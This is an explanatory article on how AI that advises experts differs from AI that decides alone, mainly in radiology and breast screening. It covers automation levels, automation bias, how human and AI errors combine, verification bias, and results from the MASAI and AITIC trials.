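# AI that advises experts and AI that decides: how the human role affects error, trust and accountability

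## What separates an AI that advises from one that decides

Doctors, judges, caseworkers and insurers increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) on decisions they used to make alone. Sometimes the AI system advises and an expert decides. In other cases the system's output takes effect without any expert looking at the case. This choice affects which mistakes reach the person the decision is about, and who has to answer for them.

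When an AI advises on a chest X-ray, it marks a suspicious shadow, and a radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans, decides whether the shadow matters and writes the report. DeepHealth, a medical imaging company, received US clearance for software of this kind in September 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). When an AI decides, it finds nothing wrong and issues a normal report itself, without a radiologist opening the image. Danish researchers tested this idea on the X-rays of 1,961 patients from four hospitals to learn how many unremarkable images an AI could clear without adding diagnostic errors (Radiological Society of North America, 2024). In breast screening, the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 to report normal exams without direct radiologist review in 32 countries (Blake, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage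 14 Conditions and File Reports*, 2026).

In decision support, an AI system gives a finding, score or recommendation and a person makes the decision. In decision-making AI, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. The same trained model can serve in either role depending on what happens after it produces an output, so its design and accuracy figures are not enough to determine which kind of system it is. If a hospital sends the output to a radiologist's screen, the model is decision support. If the hospital lets a "normal" result go straight into the patient's record, the model is decision-making AI. A hospital can also combine the two by having the software clear plainly normal scans and send the rest to a radiologist with marks on them.

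Many radiologists are not convinced that AI can safely read chest X-rays on its own. At RSNA's 2025 meeting, which included a debate on the question, 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll agreed with the radiologist Warren Gefter that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to do so, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. The poll measured only the professional opinions of those who chose to answer.

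### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and computers long before AI read X-rays, and they found it too coarse to call a whole task automated or not. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. For a chest X-ray, gathering means taking the image and fetching the patient's earlier ones. Analysis means finding any shadow and estimating whether it is a tumour. A person or a computer then chooses between a normal report and a further scan, and finally files the report or books the appointment.

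A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Software that marks shadows on a scan automates much of the analysis but leaves the choice to the radiologist. A booking system that schedules a follow-up scan at the radiologist's request automates the action and contributes nothing to the judgement. Calling both "partly automated" hides whether software contributed to the radiologist's judgement, which a patient would want to know.

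*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment that divided work unevenly between a computer and a pilot. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified a target, while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Tracking errors were highest when people did everything by hand, but people responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The findings favoured leaving the release to the pilot on grounds of measured performance rather than ethics. They show that the point at which a person takes over from the computer can affect how well the person performs, though they don't show that radiologists would respond the same way as people in a weapons task.

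The best-known scale of automation predates the four stages and goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels, starting at level 1, where the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

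The line between decision support and decision-making AI falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 nothing happens without approval, so if the radiologist is called away, the action waits, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead.

Later writers have criticised the scale for having only one dimension, so that a larger role for the computer always means a smaller one for the human. A system that does nearly all of the analysis but makes none of the choices does not easily fit on such a scale, so the four stages are a useful addition. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

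### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Discussions of AI policy usually reduce all this to three phrases. With a human in the loop, a person must act on each case before the output takes effect, as at level 5 and below. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part in the case. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the same phrases distinguish weapons that a person must fire, weapons whose attack a person can abort, and weapons that need no person.

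Engineers also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator whose skill and awareness have faded during long periods of automatic operation, making it hard to take over. A supervisor who is officially on the loop, with a screen and a stop button, may still be out of the loop in this sense because nothing has needed attention for weeks.

### The American Medical Association's billing categories

Medicine has its own classification, which grew out of billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of codes that US physicians use to report their services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI services into three categories, whose definitions the panel in charge revised in May 2026. Under the revised definitions, assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification and without drawing a conclusion.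 A physician or other qualified professional must interpret the output. Augmentative software derives such a measure, one that differs in kind from the input and contributes to managing the patient, but offers no independent interpretation. Autonomous software derives the measure and also generates the interpretation, with no physician involved while it does so.

The previous edition, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), used an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram as its example of assistive software, a non-invasive estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries as its augmentative example, and retinal imaging as its autonomous one. The electrocardiogram example shows why the panel had to redraw the boundary between assistive and augmentative software. The revised text lists risk scores under augmentative, yet also allows assistive software to use phrases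 such as "risk for". The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that applicants had trouble telling the two apart and that physicians wanted to know when they still had to interpret an output themselves. The distinction also matters more now that the panel has accepted 43 AI-classified codes, up from one in 2021.

"Autonomous" in this scheme does not mean that the software decides. The category has three levels:

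- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must use judgement to implement or reject it.
- At Level II the action is on its way, and the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop it beforehand, for example through an alert.
- At Level III the software starts the action automatically, and the action continues unless a physician steps in.

Level I is therefore decision support, even though it is labeled "autonomous", and only Levels II and III are decision-making AI with a human on the loop. The AMA specifies that "automatically" refers to the path from input to output. It classifies software by what the software produces and the role of that output in care, so a hospital manager who sees "autonomous" on a code still needs to find out what the physician does next.

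### Who signs, and whose judgement counts

Every scheme so far describes a formal role: who must approve, who may veto, or whose name goes on the report. The actual decision-maker is the person or AI whose judgement determines the outcome, whatever their formal role.

When software drafts a report, whether it advises or decides depends on how closely the expert checks the draft. Aidoc, another medical imaging company, has developed a tool called First Read that analyses a chest X-ray and writes preliminary text for the report. US regulators gave it a "breakthrough" designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). One radiologist may study the image, compare it with the draft and rewrite half the text before signing. Another, with eighty images waiting, may glance at the draft and sign. The paperwork is identical,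 but in the second case the software's judgement has determined the outcome.

One way to tell whether the AI or the expert decided is to ask what would have happened if the AI's output had been different. If a radiologist would have signed the software's draft report just as readily with the opposite conclusion, the software made the decision, but a radiologist who would have caught the error made it themselves. Agreement alone proves little, because a careful expert will also agree with an accurate system most of the time.

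Richard Frank, a physician on the AMA's coding panel, says in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician". That fairly describes the physician's formal role at Level I. Whether it describes practice depends on how much time, information and freedom to disagree the physician has. Nominal review is human review that formally exists but almost never changes an outcome. Lawmakers have struggled with the same gap between formal role and practice when defining an automated decision.

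### The two errors and how to count them

A reader, human or machine, who checks cases for a condition can make two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, is a case with the condition that the reader judges not to have it. A false positive, or false alarm, is a case without the condition that the reader judges to have it. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the reader correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition.

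Suppose 10 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a tumour, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Tumour present (10) | No tumour (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 9 true positives | 99 false positives |
| Software clears the scan | 1 false negative | 891 true negatives |

The software flags 108 scans, of which only 9, about one in twelve, show a tumour. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 10%, there would be 90 true positives and 90 false positives, so a radiologist would find half the flags correct. At low prevalence, an expert learns that most alarms are false and that nearly every cleared scan is clear. Of the 892 scans that the software clears in the table, one has a tumour. A radiologist may still find that tumour if the software only marks scans, but if it clears scans by itself, the patient receives a normal report.

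### Bias, trust, reliance and accountability

A radiologist who reviews the software's output may not correct its errors, because the software also influences the radiologist's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It can lead to a commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist sends a healthy patient for a biopsy because the software marked a harmless scar. It can also lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Even highly trained experts can make either mistake when the correct answer is on the screen.

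Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, and the two need not match. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, list trust as one influence on whether operators use automation, alongside mental workload and risk, and stress that large individual differences make this use hard to predict. A tired doctor may accept the output of a system they do not trust in order to finish a list of cases, while another may think highly of the system and still check every case out of habit. Over-reliance means accepting machine output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An override is a person's decision against the machine's output, which can correct an error or be a mistake itself. A questionnaire can measure trust, but to measure reliance a researcher needs cases in which the person and the machine disagree, preferably with the person's first opinion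 on record.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Legal liability, under which a court can order someone to pay compensation, is one form of it. A radiologist who misses a tumour may have to explain the miss to the patient, the hospital and a licensing board even if a court would find no negligence. With decision support, the expert who signed tends to be formally accountable. This suits everyone else involved, but it is hard to justify when the expert's judgement contributed little to the decision.

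### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, anticipated most of these problems in chemical plants and cockpits. She observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator leaves that operator with the tasks the designer could not automate. These tasks are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

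People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis the operator should accept or reject those decisions if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, and concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task."

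The second job requires skills that operators can lose when a process is automated. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Months of monitoring can leave an experienced operator controlling the process like an inexperienced one. Unused knowledge also becomes harder to recall, and operators need time to work out what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. In an emergency, operators lack that time and need more skill than usual because the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. The most successful systems, which almost never need intervention, might therefore require the most spending on training.

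The argument also applies to advice. Bainbridge wrote that operators who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly than those who work out the steps alone, and that following instructions gives them no practice in thinking. Advice can also make performance worse, as in a 1980 study the paper cites, where operators with computer aid still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

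*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three domains, found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Neither work tested radiologists, whose job differs from that of an operator watching dials because each image is a new task with a definite end. The worry applies most directly to a clinic where software clears the normal scans. Radiologists there would see mainly the difficult ones, and young doctors would have fewer chances to learn what a normal chest looks like.

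## How missed cases and false alarms pass through a human and a machine

An expert and an AI system can together miss more illness than either would alone, or much less, depending on how a clinic combines their answers. Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 100 of them are ill. The AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The expert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and so misses more illness than the AI but raises fewer false alarms. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the expert is equally likely to miss an ill person whether or not the AI missed them.

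The expert alone finds 80 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy ones, which makes 495 false alarms. The AI alone finds 90 and raises 990 false alarms.

### Series and parallel

In a series arrangement, the AI clears whatever looks normal and the expert reads only the cases it flags. The AI flags 90 ill people and 990 healthy ones. The expert correctly identifies 72 of the ill people (80%) as ill, but also wrongly identifies about 50 of the healthy people (5%) as ill. The clinic therefore misses 28 ill people: 10 whom the AI cleared and 18 whom the AI flagged but the expert dismissed.

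In a parallel arrangement, the expert and the AI both examine everyone, and the clinic recalls a person for further tests if either flags them. The clinic misses an ill person only if both the expert and the AI miss the illness, which happens in 10% × 20% = 2% of cases, so it finds 98 of the 100 ill people. A healthy person avoids a recall only if both clear them, which happens in 90% × 95% = 85.5% of cases. The clinic recalls the other 14.5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is about 1,436 false alarms.

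| Arrangement | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False alarms | Cases the expert reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 80 | 20 | 495 | 10,000 |
| AI alone | 90 | 10 | 990 | 0 |
| Series (expert reads what the AI flags) | 72 | 28 | about 50 | 1,080 |
| Parallel (either may recall) | 98 | 2 | about 1,436 | 10,000 |

Doctors have long combined ordinary medical tests in these two ways. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give the series rule its traditional name, "believe the negative", because one negative result makes the combined result negative. The parallel rule is called "believe the positive". The series rule cannot find more illness than either test would find alone.

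Believing the positive can greatly increase recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes a simulation by Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues in which the clinic recalled a woman if either one radiologist or an AI flagged her mammogram. This found as many cancers as two radiologists did, but recalls rose from 13.36% of women to as many as 25.45%. The higher figure is a maximum because the simulation left out arbitration, in which a further review settles disagreements.

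A series arrangement can catch some of the cases the AI misses if people also check those it has cleared. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food benefits, where reviewers look for payment errors. When the AI detected a smaller share of the errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target if reviewers checked only flagged cases, and 25 did if reviewers also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

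### When both miss the same people

The parallel arrangement misses only 2 people because the example assumes that the expert's errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose instead that the expert misses 60% of the people the AI misses, rather than 20%. The expert then misses 6 of the AI's 10 missed cases, so the clinic misses 6 people instead of 2. The expert is no less accurate than before and still misses 20 of the 100 people, but 6 of those are people the AI also missed and 14 are among the 90 it found.

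In the series arrangement, this overlap reduces missed cases. The expert dismisses 14 of the 90 ill people whom the AI flags, instead of the 18 expected if the expert's and the AI's errors were independent, so the clinic finds 76 ill people instead of 72. The effects are reversed for false alarms. If the expert and the AI wrongly flag the same healthy people, the parallel arrangement produces fewer false alarms than it would with independent errors, and the series arrangement produces more.

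*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves these relationships for tests that produce a score and checks them on mammograms. In a dataset from Atlanta, the scores of the AI and the radiologists had a correlation of 0.40 on images with cancer and only 0.09 on images without it, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At one setting, sensitivity was 72.3% for the AI and 76.3% for the radiologists. A series arrangement would find 55% of the cancers if these two rates simply multiplied, but it found 62.2%.

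That result comes from taking radiologists' past readings and removing the images the AI would have cleared, so it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as they did before. Mastrianni and colleagues consider this unlikely, since radiologists change how readily they recall patients when disease becomes more common. In the worked example, 1% of all the people are ill, compared with 8% of those the AI flags.

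The overlap between the cases a human misses and those a machine misses can be large. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, which covers bleeding in the skull on emergency scans, one radiologist missed 24 of 176 bleeds. The weakest of the three AIs found 61.4% of all the bleeds, so with independent errors it should have caught about 15 of those 24, but it caught only 6. The combined result for the radiologist and the AI also includes none of the AI's 105 false alarms, which is realistic only if the radiologist would have dismissed every false alarm that the AI added.

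Hard cases make the expert's and the AI's errors coincide even if neither sees the other's answers. Suppose 20 of the 100 ill people have only faint signs of disease. The AI misses 8 of these and 2 of the other 80, while the expert misses 14 of the faint cases and 6 of the others. Their overall sensitivities are still 90% and 80%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 40% × 70% of the 20 faint cases, or 5.6 people, and hardly anyone in the other group. That is almost three times the 2 people we would expect from the overall sensitivities alone.

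*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analyses how a reader's misses combine with those of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The share of cancers that both miss equals the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the reader and the software tend to struggle with the same cases. A developer should therefore work on the cases where the reader most needs help. In the paper's invented but realistic figures, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers while using the software. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, lowers this only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, the reader would miss 16.6%, because the reader still gets some cases wrong when the marks are right.

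Shared training material is another cause. Developers often train a model on labels from human readers and then test it against labels of the same kind. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review about inflammation at the root of a tooth, gives a formula for such a model's true sensitivity. Suppose the readers who wrote the labels find 80% of true cases, and the model scores 90% for both sensitivity and specificity against their labels. The model finds 90% of the cases the readers found, but flags the ones they missed only at its false-alarm rate of 10%. Its true sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. If an expert with the same blind spots as the readers works in parallel with this model, the pair finds only 82 of 100 ill people, rather than the 98 expected from the advertised figures. The pair would find even fewer if the model shared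 more of the readers' blind spots.

The expert and the AI also make errors on the same cases when the expert sees the AI's answer before deciding. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI systems. Working without help, groups of three raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that the language model Sonnet got wrong. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%. On questions that Sonnet got right, the raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The raters were not specialists, and the comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the change. Still, a clinic that estimates its missed cases by testing the expert and the AI separately would probably underestimate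 them.

### When a reviewer makes the AI worse

Often there is no fixed rule for combining two opinions. A reviewer sees the AI's output and may change it. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, k the share of correct outputs that the reviewer keeps, and r the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The share of correct decisions after review is

pk + (1 − p)r

The first term counts the correct outputs that survive and the second counts the wrong ones that the reviewer repairs. Review beats the AI alone if the total exceeds p. Subtracting pk from both sides gives (1 − p)r > p(1 − k), which means that the reviewer must repair more cases than they spoil. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − k) gives the reviewer's condition:

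r/(1 − k) > p/(1 − p)

If an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its wrong outputs but spoils 3% of its correct ones, the review lowers accuracy to 94.15%. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 20 of the AI's 50 errors but adds an average of 28.5 new ones. This reviewer is about 13 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. To raise accuracy, that ratio would have to be above 19, because the AI produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one.

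| AI accuracy | Ratio the reviewer must exceed | Accuracy after this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 82.75% |
| 90% | 9 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 94.15% |
| 99% | 99 | 96.43% |

The same person improves accuracy when checking the first two systems but lowers it when checking the others. Review stops helping once the AI's own accuracy reaches r/(r + 1 − k), here about 93%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this expression for a language model that revises its own answers, and shows that accuracy moves towards that value with each round of revision. If an AI is right 99% of the time, even a reviewer who caught every error would lower accuracy by overturning more than about 1% of its correct outputs.

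*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that when someone scores the same cases before and after a review, the change in the number of correct answers is exactly the number repaired minus the number spoiled. In one experiment, the language model Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems. After it received worked solutions from a weaker model, Mistral, it repaired 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 correct ones, and its score fell to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, it repaired 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its score rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Reitich tested models, so these rates are not evidence of how often a doctor or caseworker would spoil a correct output.

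People can lower accuracy by rejecting a machine's correct advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with the help of a model that was 90% accurate. They were right 76% of the time, but would have been right about 89% of the time if they had accepted every prediction.

A more accurate AI may also make the reviewer worse at catching its errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and that errors become rare as accuracy improves. The reviewer's r may therefore fall just as the condition requires it to be higher.

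### Separate sums for misses and false alarms

The condition counts all errors equally, which can hide the ones that matter most. In the worked example, the AI alone is right about 90% of the 10,000 people. When the expert reviews the cases it flags, accuracy rises to 99.2%, but the number of missed illnesses also rises, from 10 to 28. Because only 1% of the people are ill, a clinic that sent everyone home unexamined would be 99% accurate and miss every illness.

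The solution is to calculate accuracy separately for ill and healthy people. The AI flags 90% of ill people, and the expert confirms 80% of those flags. The expert never sees the people the AI cleared, so cannot correct its missed cases. Accuracy among ill people therefore falls from 90% to 72%. The AI correctly clears 90% of healthy people, and the expert corrects 95% of the false alarms, which raises accuracy to 99.5%.

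The review adds 18 misses and removes about 940 false alarms. Leaving aside the expert's time, it is worthwhile only if one miss does less harm than about 52 false alarms. A clinic might accept the review if a miss means a short delay and a false alarm means surgery, but it would probably refuse if a miss means an untreated cancer and a false alarm means a second scan.

Reviewers' k and r differ between the two kinds of error. When raters in the experiment by Shi and colleagues saw Sonnet's candidate answers, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on unsafe plans but rose on safe plans. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) found a similar split in tennis, where a machine reviews the umpire's calls. On balls landing close to the line, electronic review corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Umpires also made more wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong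 "out" calls when review was available. A calculation that uses the first judge's error rates from before review was introduced would therefore be inaccurate.

### Errors that surface late or never

A clinic learns about false alarms much sooner than about misses. When the AI flags someone, a further scan or a biopsy soon shows whether the alarm was false. But when the AI clears someone who is ill, that person goes home. Some of these misses are never discovered, and others may be discovered only when symptoms appear, perhaps years later and at another hospital, where nobody connects the diagnosis with the old scan.

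Staff in the worked example would therefore hear about most of the AI's 990 false alarms and few of its 10 misses. Strigini and colleagues note that readers may see too few of a machine's misses to notice a change in the miss rate. In lending, the false alarms are hidden instead, because a bank finds out which borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

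Researchers face the same problem when they measure accuracy. Verification bias arises when they confirm the true condition of only some patients, or use different tests to confirm it for different patients. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Suppose a researcher gives a definitive test to all 1,080 people the AI flagged but to only a tenth of the 8,920 it cleared, or about 1 ill person and 891 healthy ones. The AI's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but among the people tested, it found 90 of 91 ill people (99% sensitivity) and cleared 891 of 1,881 healthy ones (47% specificity).

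The researcher can correct for this by counting each person in the tested tenth ten times, but the estimate then depends on very few people. If that tenth contained no ill people, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, and if it contained two, it would be 82%. Cronin and Vickers (2008) tested such corrections on simulated data in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the number of known misses varied from 0 to 4, the corrected area ranged from 0.550 to 0.852.

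Much of the medical evidence comes from studies that did not fully check for missed cases. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 breast-screening studies, of which only 7 linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of studies on thyroid lumps, found that verification bias was the most common bias, because laboratories generally examine only the lumps that surgeons remove. *Multi-site observational evaluation of Breast AI™-supported ultrasound risk stratification* reports that patients rated low-risk by the AI seldom had cancer. But tissue samples came mainly from patients referred for further investigation, and some low-risk patients had no long-term follow-up, so the low cancer rate is least certain for the patients such a system would send home.

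### One model at many sites

Suppose fifty clinics screen people for tumours. If each clinic has its own expert, the experts tend to miss different tumours, so a patient whose tumour is overlooked by one has a fair chance of having it found by another. If all fifty use the same model, patients with a kind of tumour that it misses get a normal result at every clinic, and a second opinion may come from the same software.

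A fault in the model can also affect every clinic at once. If an update lowers the model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, each clinic misses 20 people instead of 10, which adds 500 misses across the fifty clinics. The same drop in one expert's sensitivity would add 10. A clinic is unlikely to notice its ten extra misses, because most of them are discovered late.

Using a second model may help less than hoped. In the data that Shi and colleagues collected, the errors of two language models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, while human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41. Those were language tasks, and the errors of two image-reading systems might overlap more or less.

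Using the same model at every clinic does make an error easier to fix. A supplier that finds a fault can correct it at all fifty clinics with one update, whereas fifty experts would each need retraining. Pooled records could also reveal a pattern that no single clinic could see, if somebody follows up the people the model cleared.

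## Breast cancer screening with the radiologist in different roles

European breast screening programmes are a good place to compare different roles for an AI because they already combine two opinions on every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In double reading, two readers each examine a woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main ways UK centres then use arbitration. Some centres arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others also arbitrate recalls that both readers want. In Germany, the two readers and a head radiologist discuss every scan that either reader found suspicious, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and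 colleagues, 2025).

Double reading therefore starts as a parallel arrangement, because either reader can flag a possible cancer, and ends as a series arrangement, because the arbitrators can dismiss the flag. An AI can join at several points, and where it joins determines which of its errors a person can still correct.

Screening programmes learn about many of their misses from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. False alarms can also do lasting harm. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that European programmes typically recall about 3–7% of women and US ones 10–12%. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. In US records of more than 3.5 million screenings, 77% of women returned for screening after a correct all-clear, but only 61% did after a false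 alarm that led to early follow-up scans. Another study cited in the paper found that women who stayed away after a false alarm had about three times the odds of an interval cancer, so false alarms may contribute to later misses.

### Triage with a radiologist on every scan

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots on those that scored 8 or more. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Sossavi and colleagues note that radiologists also had a rule to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

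The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and that the number of readings fell by 44.2%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm.

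The trial mainly tested whether women in the AI group would have more interval cancers. They had 1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 in the control group, or roughly 82 women against 93. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arrangement non-inferior, meaning acceptably close to ordinary reading, if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The result met that standard, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That range includes no change, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

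The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Interval cancers count as misses in this calculation, so the AI group's sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Around two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

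Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Encouragingly, fewer interval cancers were invasive with AI (75 against 89) and fewer were large or advanced (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description.

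MASAI also took the second reader away from most scans while giving the remaining readers marks on the riskier ones, so its results cannot show the effect of either change alone. It is still the best evidence available on AI in screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) rates the certainty of the evidence from this single randomised trial as moderate. It found that the more precise gains in detection came from non-randomised studies, as one would expect if those studies compared groups that already differed.

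### Scans that no radiologist reads

In the Spanish trial AITIC, the same software cleared some scans without a radiologist. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the scans of 31,301 women in Córdoba, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Under the AI strategy, the software reported scans with a score of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its help. The software cleared 19,917 scans, which cut the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768.

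Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%. The researchers had set a limit of 5% on that increase. Cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6%, which is entirely above the limit, so the AI strategy clearly failed on recalls. Under either strategy, 13% of recalled women had cancer, but false alarms rose from 4.2% of women to 4.8%.

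Clearing a scan cannot find a cancer, so the gain must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support. The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy found 54 that the standard one missed, and the standard strategy found 24 that the AI one missed. Of those 24, 11 were in scans the software had cleared, and 13 were in scans that two radiologists had read with its help and had not recalled.

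Two readings of the same scan often differ, so chance may explain many of those 13. The software's influence on the radiologists may explain some. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists read 758 scans, half of them with cancer. With AI support, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. Sánchez also cites a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

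*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The 11 excludes another 13 cancers that radiologists dismissed while using the software. With those included, the fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

Eleven cancers in 19,917 cleared scans is about one in 1,800. Reading all those scans twice took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers, compared with about 316 for the standard strategy as a whole. The missed cancers also appear to have been hard to see, since ScreenPoint Medical reports that only one of the two radiologists had noticed anything in 91% of them. A clinic short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use those hours elsewhere.

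However, the researchers know about the 11 cancers only because two radiologists read the cleared scans under the standard strategy. A clinic that adopted the AI strategy would not have those readings. The trial also could not compare interval cancers between the strategies, because every woman went through both.

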